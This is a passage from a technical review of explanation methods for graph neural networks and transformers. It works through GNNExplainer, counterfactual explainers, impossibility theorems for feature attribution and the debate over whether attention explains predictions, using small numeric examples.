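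Taken literally, the objective can give a good score to an explanation that reverses the network's decision. In the example with four accounts, the probability of fraud is 0.95 if only the circle remains and 0.05 if no edges remain. The entropy is 0.29 bits in both cases, so the empty graph scores as well as the circle despite getting the opposite label. Ying and colleagues offer a version that avoids this by replacing the entropy with the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the network originally predicted, and implementations generally use that version.

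The number of subgraphs is too large to test them all, so GNNExplainer relaxes the problem. It gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, called a soft mask, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

$$\min_{w}\; -\log P(\hat y\mid G_w)+\alpha\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}+\beta H(w)$$

Here ŷ is the label the network predicted and G_w is the graph with weighted edges. The α term penalises large explanations, and the β term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A weight of 0.8 represents an 80% chance that the edge belongs to the subgraph. To be exact, the method would have to average its loss over many random subgraphs, but it instead runs the network once on the weighted graph. With weights of 0.8 on the circle and 0 on the salary, the averaged loss would be 1.51, while the single run gives 0.66. Ying and colleagues justify this shortcut by assuming convexity. They acknowledge that neural networks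 violate this assumption, but report good results in practice.

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0 and every weight starts at 0.5. Then z is 6 × 0.125 − 0.5 − 3 = −2.75. Increasing a circle edge's weight raises z, and increasing the salary's weight lowers it, so gradient descent moves the circle's weights towards 1 and the salary's towards 0. A threshold, such as 0.5, then turns the soft mask into a subgraph. The table compares the possible results.

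| Edges kept | z | P(fraud) | −ln P | Loss with a penalty of 0.1 per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| The circle | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Two edges of the circle | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| The salary only | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 4.12 |
| None | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The circle has the lowest loss only because the penalty per edge is small. If the penalty were above 1 per edge, the empty graph would have the lowest loss. The size of an explanation therefore depends partly on the user's settings, and Ying and colleagues capped the size at 10 for their real-world graphs.

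GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over node features. Setting a feature to zero would hide its importance if its value was already close to zero, so the method replaces masked features with values drawn from other nodes. When the decision is about a single node, the explanatory subgraph tends to be connected, because a detached edge cannot pass messages to that node. When the decision is about a whole graph, the subgraph may have disconnected parts, and Ying and colleagues suggest keeping the largest one if the explanation should be a single chemical group.

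### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer has to repeat its optimisation for every decision. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced, trains a second neural network to produce the masks. This generator takes the vectors that the graph network computed for an edge's two end nodes and returns a score s for the edge. (For a decision about one node, it also takes that node's vector.) During training, PGExplainer samples an edge weight from each score:

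$$\hat e_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+s_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 and σ is the same S-shaped function that turns z into a probability. As the "temperature" τ falls, the sampled weights approach 0 or 1. A score of 2, for example, makes an edge present about 88% of the time. The formula is smooth, so gradients can pass through the sampling step and train the generator on many graphs at once. Explaining a new graph then takes one pass over its edges. Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer, not counting the generator's training.

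GNNExplainer and PGExplainer can disagree about the same molecule. For one molecule in a set of 4,337 labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, PGExplainer returned both nitro groups (NO₂), while GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and part of one nitro group. Luo and colleagues call PGExplainer's answer correct because carbon rings also occur in harmless molecules. Ying and colleagues had counted the rings as part of a correct explanation. Both judgements rest on chemistry, so they address whether an explanation is plausible but cannot establish which atoms the graph network used.

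Mask methods score edges separately and then assemble them into a subgraph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents SubgraphX, which scores whole connected subgraphs instead. It starts from the full graph and removes nodes one at a time until few enough remain. Nodes can be removed in many different orders, so SubgraphX chooses among them with a Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries a sequence of removals, records how good the resulting subgraph was, and then favours removals that led to good results or that it has rarely tried.

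The score is a Shapley value, with the candidate subgraph as one player and each remaining node as another. In the payment example, the group {A, B} has no effect on z on its own. Its Shapley value is 2.5 because it completes the circle whenever C is present. The group {A, B, C} has a value of 5.5, the average of the 6 it adds without D and the 5 it adds with D. To save time, SubgraphX counts only the players that message passing can reach and samples their combinations. Even so, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the search tree grows exponentially, which rules the method out for large graphs.

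### Edge gradients and what the methods have in common

Gradient methods treat an edge's weight as a continuous input. In the example, ∂z/∂w is 6 for each of the circle's three edges and −1 for the salary. Occlusion, which deletes one edge and measures the drop in z, gives the same numbers. Both methods therefore assign the circle's edges a total of 18, although the circle adds only 6 to z. The Shapley values would be 2 for each of the circle's edges and −1 for the salary, which add up to 5, the difference in z between the full graph and the empty one.

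Gradients and occlusion can assign an edge different importance when a signal crosses it in more than one layer. If the signal crosses twice, the score depends on the square of the edge's weight, w². At w = 1, the gradient is 2, but deleting the edge lowers the score by only 1. In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods agree in linear networks if the edge has a separate weight in each layer.

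GNNExplainer's edge weights are also related to gradients. If the gradient for an edge is positive at every weight between 0 and 1, the weight that maximises the mutual information is 1, and if the gradient is negative throughout, it is 0. In these cases the weight depends on the gradient's sign and not its size, so an edge with a strong effect on the prediction can receive the same weight as one with a weak effect. In a test with a one-layer network that predicted whether a node had more red or blue neighbours, keeping only the edges with positive gradients reproduced GNNExplainer's masks almost exactly (cosine similarity 0.998, where 1 means identical up to scale). With a four-layer network that predicted the distance to an infected node, the similarity was 0.85.

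The proof covers mostly linear networks with two classes, and considers one edge at a time. On real data, few gradients changed sign when the network labelled single nodes, but almost all changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1 when it labelled whole graphs, including molecules. The theorem's condition therefore fails for most molecular explanations, although the masks often still resembled those the simple sign rule would give.

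A GNNExplainer mask does not distinguish evidence against a prediction from irrelevant information, because it gives both a weight near zero. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) describes the same limitation for fraud models. In the payment example, the salary is evidence that A is legitimate, but the mask drops it. He and colleagues recovered such evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target.

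Several other methods are closely related. EiG-Search ranks edges and builds a subgraph from the ranking. With its usual settings, its edge scores are occlusion scores. GNN-LRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs by assigning relevance to walks, the routes that signals take through the layers. GOAt writes the network's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. These shares can be calculated from the same walks, as He and colleagues show. The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, but their method identifies the most relevant walk exactly without listing them all. In the infection task, it recovered the true path 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an earlier approximation.

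### Counterfactual explainers

A counterfactual explainer searches for the smallest edit that changes the prediction. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) states the problem as

$$G^*=\arg\min_{G'}\;\Delta(G,G')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi(G')\neq\Phi(G)$$

where Φ is the network and Δ measures the difference between two graphs, for example as a number of edges.

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method for explaining decisions about single nodes by only deleting edges. It learns a number for each edge, converts it to a value between 0 and 1, and deletes the edge if the value is below 0.5. The loss penalises each deletion and, while the network still predicts its original label, also pushes it away from that label. After a fixed number of steps, the method returns the smallest set of deletions it has found that changes the label.

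For account A, deleting any one of the three transfers in the circle lowers z to −4 and the probability of fraud to 0.02. The smallest counterfactual is therefore a single edge, and any of the three works equally well. GNNExplainer returned all three edges. Both answers are correct, because the whole circle is sufficient for the label and each of its edges is necessary. An investigator who wants to know what pattern triggered the alert needs the whole circle, but an account holder who wants to know what would have prevented it needs only one transfer. Lucic and colleagues call finding these two kinds of explanation "fundamentally different problems".

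Gradient descent may also miss the smallest edit. The three transfers start with equal values and have equal gradients, so CF-GNNExplainer would push them below the threshold together and delete all three. Real networks are rarely this symmetrical.

Deletion cannot explain every prediction. Suppose C has not paid A, and the network labels A legitimate. No deletion can complete the circle, but adding a transfer from C to A changes the label. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives a medical example. A network trained on known drug interactions predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. A counterfactual shows that the network would instead predict a risk of hypersensitivity if drug A also interacted with drug C. Records of drug interactions are incomplete, so this would be a reason to investigate further if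 the patient already takes drug C. Most existing methods still rely on deletion, according to *ATEX-CF* (2026), which presents addition as a complement for cases that deletion fails to explain.

A tiny edit to the graph can also change the label by exploiting a quirk of one network's parameters. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) checks for this with a second network trained to imitate the first. If the edit changes only the original network's label, the paper treats the edited graph as an adversarial example rather than a faithful explanation. The check is indirect, since it would miss a quirk that both networks share and would reject an explanation that correctly shows a peculiarity of the original network.

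### Impossible graphs, ties and cost

An edge is either present or absent, so an explainer that uses a soft mask tests graphs that cannot exist, such as a molecule with 0.8 of a bond. Deleting an edge can be just as unrealistic. Cutting the bond between a nitro group and a carbon ring leaves two fragments, each containing an atom that is missing a bond. The network learned from whole molecules, so its output for the fragments may provide little information about any real compound. Adding edges can instead give an atom too many bonds, such as five for carbon.

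*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that deleting one bond was enough to change the prediction for every mutagenic molecule in a set where a nitro group on a benzene ring defined the mutagenic class. The paper concludes that explainers need chemical knowledge, because such edits may only damage the molecule. A chemist would rather see the nitro group replaced by a hydrogen atom, but that takes several coordinated edits.

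Bechtoldt and Bender point out that most methods record only whether two atoms are joined, so they cannot distinguish single, double and aromatic bonds or represent a change between them. Their method edits atom and bond types with a generative model that has learned what realistic molecules look like. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that proposes suitable changes. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks with Large Language Models* (2024) takes a simpler precaution and reports results separately for chemically stable counterfactual molecules.

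Payment networks have no valency rules, but deleting a transfer can still make their features inconsistent. If one feature of account A is the total money it has received, deleting C's transfer to A without lowering that total creates an impossible record, because the total exceeds the sum of the remaining transfers.

Ties are another problem. Suppose A also belongs to a second circle with accounts E and F, which adds another 6 to z. Either circle alone is sufficient, and the size penalty favors either one over both. A mask method might return either circle, and an investigator who saw only that one would not know about the other. The smallest counterfactual now deletes one edge from each circle, which can be done in nine ways.

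*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues, 2025) may describe this problem at a larger scale. Its network classifies particle traces in a neutrino detector, and its edges come from a geometric procedure that joins nearby points. GNNExplainer gave the edges nearly uniform scores, which made the explanations useless. The researchers suspected that many edges were redundant, and this was supported when the network performed equally well after they limited the number of edges per node.

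An explanation may hold only for a very narrow range of inputs. To test how narrow that range is, *Explaining Deep Graph Networks with Molecular Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes comparing GNNExplainer's output for a molecule with its output for that molecule's counterfactuals, which are edited versions of it.

Computing time limits all of these searches. A molecule with 24 atoms and 25 bonds has about 10 million combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. When Villia and colleagues ran such a search on molecules of roughly this size, it averaged 43 seconds per molecule and often ran out of time. Learned methods shift computation to training. D4Explainer, which uses a generative diffusion model, needed about 31 hours of training on one set of sentence graphs and then 7 seconds per graph. Even calculating the smallest number of edits between two graphs can be slow. The exact calculation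 is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so *GCFX* (2026) uses a neural approximation.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node attend to every other node, even if no edge joins them. To preserve the graph's structure, it gives each node a positional encoding, a vector that describes the node's place in the graph. Some designs, including the widely used GPS, also contain message-passing layers.

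This removes the k-step limit that the earlier methods rely on, because any node can affect any other within one layer. Restricting the search to nearby nodes, as SubgraphX does when it chooses which nodes count as players, could therefore leave out the actual reason for the decision. Deleting the edge between two nodes also no longer disconnects them, because they can still exchange information through attention.

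If a network uses positional encodings, an explainer that deletes an edge must either keep the old encodings or recalculate them. If it keeps them, the network still receives some information about the deleted edge. If it recalculates them, the input at many other nodes may also change, and the change in output is then no longer due only to the loss of that edge's messages.

*Interpreting Graph Transformers for Long-Range Interactions* adapts two familiar methods to GPS. AttentionExplainer rescales and averages the attention matrices from all layers, selects the nodes that the target node attends to most, and can connect them to the target by the shortest paths in the graph. Because attention can reach a distant node directly, the nodes along a path may have played no part in the decision, even though the result looks like an ordinary explanatory subgraph. The method also shares a weakness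 with attention maps in other transformers, because it ignores the value vectors.

IGExplainer applies integrated gradients to the edges. Its baseline graph keeps the positional encodings but has every edge weight set to zero, so the attributions explain only how much the edge weights change the score. Attention and the encodings may still carry most of the structure without the edge weights. If a score is 2.0 with all the edges and 1.5 without them, the edge attributions add up to 0.5 and leave the other 1.5 unexplained.

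The project tried both methods on only two graphs, one synthetic and one derived from an image, and neither involved medicine or finance. An explanation that covered every route information takes through a graph transformer would have to score edges, attention between unconnected nodes and positional encodings together.

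## Theorems on what feature scores can reveal

Suppose two models each take two features, A and B, that are either present or absent, and the baseline input has neither. One model outputs 1 only if both are present, and the other outputs 1 if at least one is. A patient has both features.

| Model | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Output after removing A |
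|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The output rises by 1 when the second feature is added in the "and" model, and when the first is added in the "or" model. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.5 in both models. Integrated gradients give the same scores if the models are written as AB and A + B − AB.

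A doctor might want to know whether the prediction would change without A. It would for one model but not the other, and because the scores are identical, the doctor can't tell which from them. The scores correctly divide the output of 1 between two features with equal roles, but it would be a mistake to infer from them what happens when a feature changes.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that this problem is very general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which is an average if there are several baseline inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score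 depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients have both properties for reasonably smooth models. The usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values from patients in general, also has both.

For a feature that does not interact with others, the only score that satisfies the two properties is the function's value for this patient minus its average over the baseline. The score therefore does not indicate whether the function is rising or falling at the patient's value.

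For example, suppose two models predict risk from a blood value. The patient's value is 5 and the baseline is 2. Straight lines connect these outputs:

| Blood value | 2 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (patient) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Risk in model 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The blood value has a score of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in both models. Lowering the blood value from 5 to 4 would reduce the predicted risk in model 1 and increase it in model 2.

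The theorem needs two assumptions for this construction to work on any example. First, the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about (here, 4 to 6). Second, the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption. Under both assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both.

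Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" (the null hypothesis) and "the output falls" (the alternative). Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it. Both refer to the worst case among all models that fit the description. The theorem states that

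$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. This reaches the limit, so no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The last step of the proof considers two models that fit the opposing descriptions but have the same scores. The user must treat them alike, so the user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h in both cases. Specificity is then at most 1 − h and sensitivity at most h, so their sum is at most 1.

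### How often the scores mislead

A worst-case result might not matter much if the bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked how often they occur in a very simple class of one-feature models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the score and the slope had opposite signs for 25% to 50% of the models, assuming a baseline in which x averages zero and xⁿ averages between ½ and 1. For instance, with a = 1, n = 2 and an average x² of 0.6, the slope is +1 but the score is −0.6.

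They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, and computed explanations for 20 test examples per network. The two tasks were to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range.

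SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The results for integrated gradients also depended on the baseline, and there was no way to know beforehand which baseline would work.

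The networks were small and standard, not transformers or graph neural networks. The image tests also treated each pixel as a feature. A radiologist would want a score for a whole lesion, and near-chance results for single pixels do not show that scores for larger regions are equally uninformative.

### Questions with reliable answers

The theorem concerns what scores can guarantee for all models in a rich class. It does not prove that the scores are misleading for a particular trained model, and a user who knows more about the model may be able to interpret them correctly. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients both recover the behaviour of a linear model.

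The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently small change in a feature, the gradient always shows correctly whether the output is sensitive to that change. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for such small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. How small the change must be depends on the model, and gradients can fail for larger changes, as in the earlier example of a score that has levelled off.

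A more general solution is to run the model on altered inputs and check how its outputs change. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, testing five random values of a single feature would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. For ten features changing together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection probability over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct tests therefore work best for narrow questions, such as whether the prediction changes when the watermark is covered.

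### Words and edges that are present or absent

Pixel intensities and blood values vary continuously, so the theorem applies to them directly. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the proof also extends to features with more than a few distinct values, such as age in years. It doesn't cover binary features, such as whether a word appears in a clinical note or an edge appears in a graph.

When a model has a single present-or-absent feature that is absent in the baseline, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the difference between the model's outputs with and without it. The same is true of many such features if their effects are additive. Scores for present-or-absent features can therefore mislead about the effect of removal only when the features interact.

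Attention and message passing make features interact. If a class of models can represent both "A and B" and "A or B", then no rule based on Shapley values can reliably determine whether removing A would change the output, for the same reason as in the proof above. Similarly, in the fraud example, deleting one edge of the circle lowers the score by three times that edge's Shapley value.

Even a Shapley value of zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of A and B is present, and the patient has both. The output is 0, and so are both Shapley values, because adding either feature first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Yet removing either one would change the output to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect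 on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may have been right, but the Shapley values alone could not establish it.

Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a single word, but mapping every interaction among ten words would take 1,024 runs. The theorem does not cover attention maps, Grad-CAM or GNNExplainer's masks, because their values do not have to add up to any particular total. Their exclusion is not evidence that they are more informative.

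### Relevance as a guarantee

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) base a separate criticism on logic in *Explainability is Not a Game*. They look for sets of features that, when held fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. For a patient with both features, the model "A and B" has one abductive explanation, {A, B}, while "A or B" has two, {A} and {B}. Abductive explanations can therefore distinguish models that Shapley values cannot.

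*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) objects that SHAP can give relevant features a score of zero and irrelevant features a nonzero score. Its example, which is small enough to check by hand, is a model with two features, each 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. The input to explain has both features equal to 1.

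Only the first feature matters here, since the output stays at 1 whatever value the second takes. SHAP starts from the average output over all four inputs, which is 0.75. Fixing the first feature makes the average 1, fixing the second makes it 1.25, and fixing both makes it 1. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is fixed first and −0.25 if it is fixed second, so its score is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 or 0, so its score is 0.25. These values are exact, so better estimation would not change them.

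Marques-Silva and Huang examined every non-constant yes/no function of four yes/no features. More than 99% of the functions showed at least one of the problems on their list. None showed a complete reversal, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of yes/no features from four up, there are functions in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not. This result applies directly to inputs whose parts are either present or absent.

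*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined published decision trees for cases where an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one. One tree classifies patients by age, place of residence and signs such as vomiting, neck stiffness and petechiae (small spots of bleeding in the skin). The problem occurred for 151 of the 768 possible patients (19.7%). In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, it occurred for 82 of 486 inputs.

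One of those patients, who was over five and had no petechiae, illustrates the dispute. Age together with vomiting status was enough to guarantee the prediction, as was age together with place of residence. Petechiae were therefore irrelevant, yet their absence scored −0.14, about three times the size of the vomiting score (0.04). The negative score means that the absence of petechiae, averaged over the other features' possible values, shifts the tree's output towards the other class. A doctor could reasonably find that useful. SHAP measures how much a feature shifts the average output, while abductive explanations identify features that together guarantee the prediction, so a feature can matter in one sense and not in the other.

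Some object that the critics' definition of relevance is only one among several. The critics argue that it follows an established tradition in logic, and that a feature irrelevant under their definition remains irrelevant if one considers only the sets with the fewest features. This is true, but both definitions require a guarantee, so it does not explain why a user should prefer guarantees to averages. Létoffé and colleagues also acknowledge a controversy over how their definition relates to abduction in logic.

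The same group has since narrowed its criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but changes the quantity it divides. In the version based on abductive explanations, a set of features has the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The two features in the small example then correctly score 1 and 0. However, "A and B" and "A or B" both still give each feature a score of 0.5, so the corrected scores cannot show what would happen if A were removed.

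Guarantees also take a lot of computation and may be too strict for images. An abductive explanation of a breast scan would have to hold whatever the remaining patches contained, even if no scanner could produce the resulting image. It might therefore need to include almost the whole scan.

A related problem affects developers who delete features with an average SHAP score near zero. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives small functions that depend on a feature whose score is zero for every input in the data. In these examples, the scores stop being zero when the calculation also includes combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data.

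### Advice on what to change

A person who receives an unfavourable decision may want to know how to change it. Computer scientists call such a change recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) asks whether feature scores can reliably provide it. The paper treats the scores as a direction in which the person's features could change to reach a better outcome. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a sufficient improvement whenever one is within reach. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes the scores jump.

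They proved that for any reasonable way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no method can have both properties. The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works if x is at least −0.75, and moving left works if x is at most 0.75. So the arrow must point left below −0.75 and right above 0.75. If it changes gradually from left to right, it must have zero length somewhere in between, and there the person gets no advice even though moving in either direction would work.

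A co-author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. A program accepts a portrait only if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help. For a rejected photo of this kind, the maps from the gradient methods, SHAP and one version of LIME would not have helped the applicant, because each gave every pixel the same score. That score was zero for the gradient methods, tiny and negative for SHAP, and large and positive for LIME.

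Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse if any is within reach, but they can give opposite advice to two nearly identical people. Fokkema and colleagues argue that providing recourse should take priority over giving similar people similar advice when the two goals conflict. They suggest listing several possible changes instead of one, which would make sudden changes in advice less of a problem. The conflict disappears for some simple models, including linear ones, in which the nearest acceptable input is always unique.

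This result complicates a common test of explanations, which checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. A sudden change in the explanation may indicate noise, but it can also be correct if the best action switches at that point. The theorem assumes continuous features, so it does not directly cover deleting words or edges.

### Correlated features and retraining

All the results above concern a single trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens to a ranking of features when developers retrain the model. For example, body weight and body mass index are strongly correlated, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed might produce equally accurate models, one relying mainly on weight and the other on body mass index.

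The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking. It is faithful if it follows the order of the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. (In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, completeness instead means that scores add up.) No ranking can have all three properties if retraining can reverse the order of two features. A complete ranking must put either weight or body mass index first. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

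How much this matters depends on how often the order reverses. If training treats two correlated features symmetrically, each ranks above the other in half of the runs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Most of the detailed measurements come from gradient-boosted decision trees, so the rates may differ for transformers and graph neural networks.

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models, averages each feature's SHAP importance across them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. But for two measurements of cell nuclei in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and the reversals stopped only with 50. Training that many large transformers would often be too expensive.

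The theorem is about a feature's overall importance, not its role in one decision. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are on average at least as unstable as overall rankings, because averaging over many patients removes some of the noise. Their argument assumes that averaging doesn't change the gap between two features' scores. For a particular patient, the gap may be much larger than average, which would make the ranking more stable.

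Averaging also means that the explanation describes a group of models rather than the one the hospital uses. An error in a patient's recorded height can change the hospital model's prediction if the model relies on body mass index, but not if it relies on weight. If the two features tied in an average over 25 models, the average would hide this difference. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning that they may be unstable, alongside the average.

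## Experiments that test explanations of transformers

Theorems can establish what feature scores guarantee, but not how well an explanation method works on a particular trained model, so researchers test that by experiment. They can't check a heatmap against a transformer's true reasons because they have no record of them. Instead, they change something that should affect a faithful explanation in a predictable way, such as the model's weights, the cause of the label or the input.

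### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap reflects what a model learned, replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image networks layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They also shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to the images' content, so the resulting maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

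Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and so keeps traces of the image whatever the gradients are. But the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once.

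None of these networks was a transformer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a transformer and found little similarity between the maps before and after. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) did the same with a transformer that scores parts of an object, and the correlation fell to zero on photographs of birds and aircraft. Each paper tested a model that it proposed.

A heatmap can pass this test without being faithful. Inverting a perfectly faithful heatmap would make the least important patches brightest, but the inverted map would still pass because it also changes with the weights.

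### Planting a known cause

Failing the test does not prove that a method is unsound either. In a photograph with one central object, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the object's outline, and their maps will then look alike even if the method is sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoided this by using images that contain two objects, a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. One network learned to name the digit, and another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation had failed the test in 2018, but it passed on these images. It highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed clearly from those of an untrained network.

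Developers can test heatmaps by planting a known cause for a model's predictions. For example, they could add a small grey square to every malignant training scan, train a model, confirm that removing the square changes its predictions, and then check whether the heatmaps mark the square. The result would apply only to the model trained on the altered scans, not to the one the hospital uses. A square is also easier to highlight than a diffuse change in tissue texture.

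### Deleting and restoring patches

Deletion tests use the deployed model and real scans. The tester ranks the patches by their scores, removes them from highest to lowest, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. The area under the confidence curve is the deletion score, and lower is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

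Suppose the model's confidence in "malignant" is 0.8 for the whole scan. The tester removes the patches a quarter at a time, following the explanation's ranking, and confidence becomes 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The area under the confidence curve is 0.30. If removing patches in a random order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is 0.50. Confidence eventually falls whatever the ranking, so a score of 0.30 is hard to interpret without the random order for comparison.

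### The dispute over attention

The best-known debate about whether an explanation is faithful concerned attention weights in models older than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The tasks included judging film reviews and recognising diabetes or the type of anaemia from hospital discharge summaries.

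Researchers reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task and class, where 1 means the same order. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the prediction within 0.01 of the original. In one negative film review, the network's own weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the output was the same.

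Diabetes was an exception, in that altering the weights did change the prediction when the network detected the disease, probably because the prediction depended on a few telltale words. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the attention layer might never produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text. Finding other weights that give the same output also doesn't show that the network's own weights played no part. They argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

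They added that some tasks were unsuitable for settling the question. On one news task, attention was hardly needed, since giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, the same change lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

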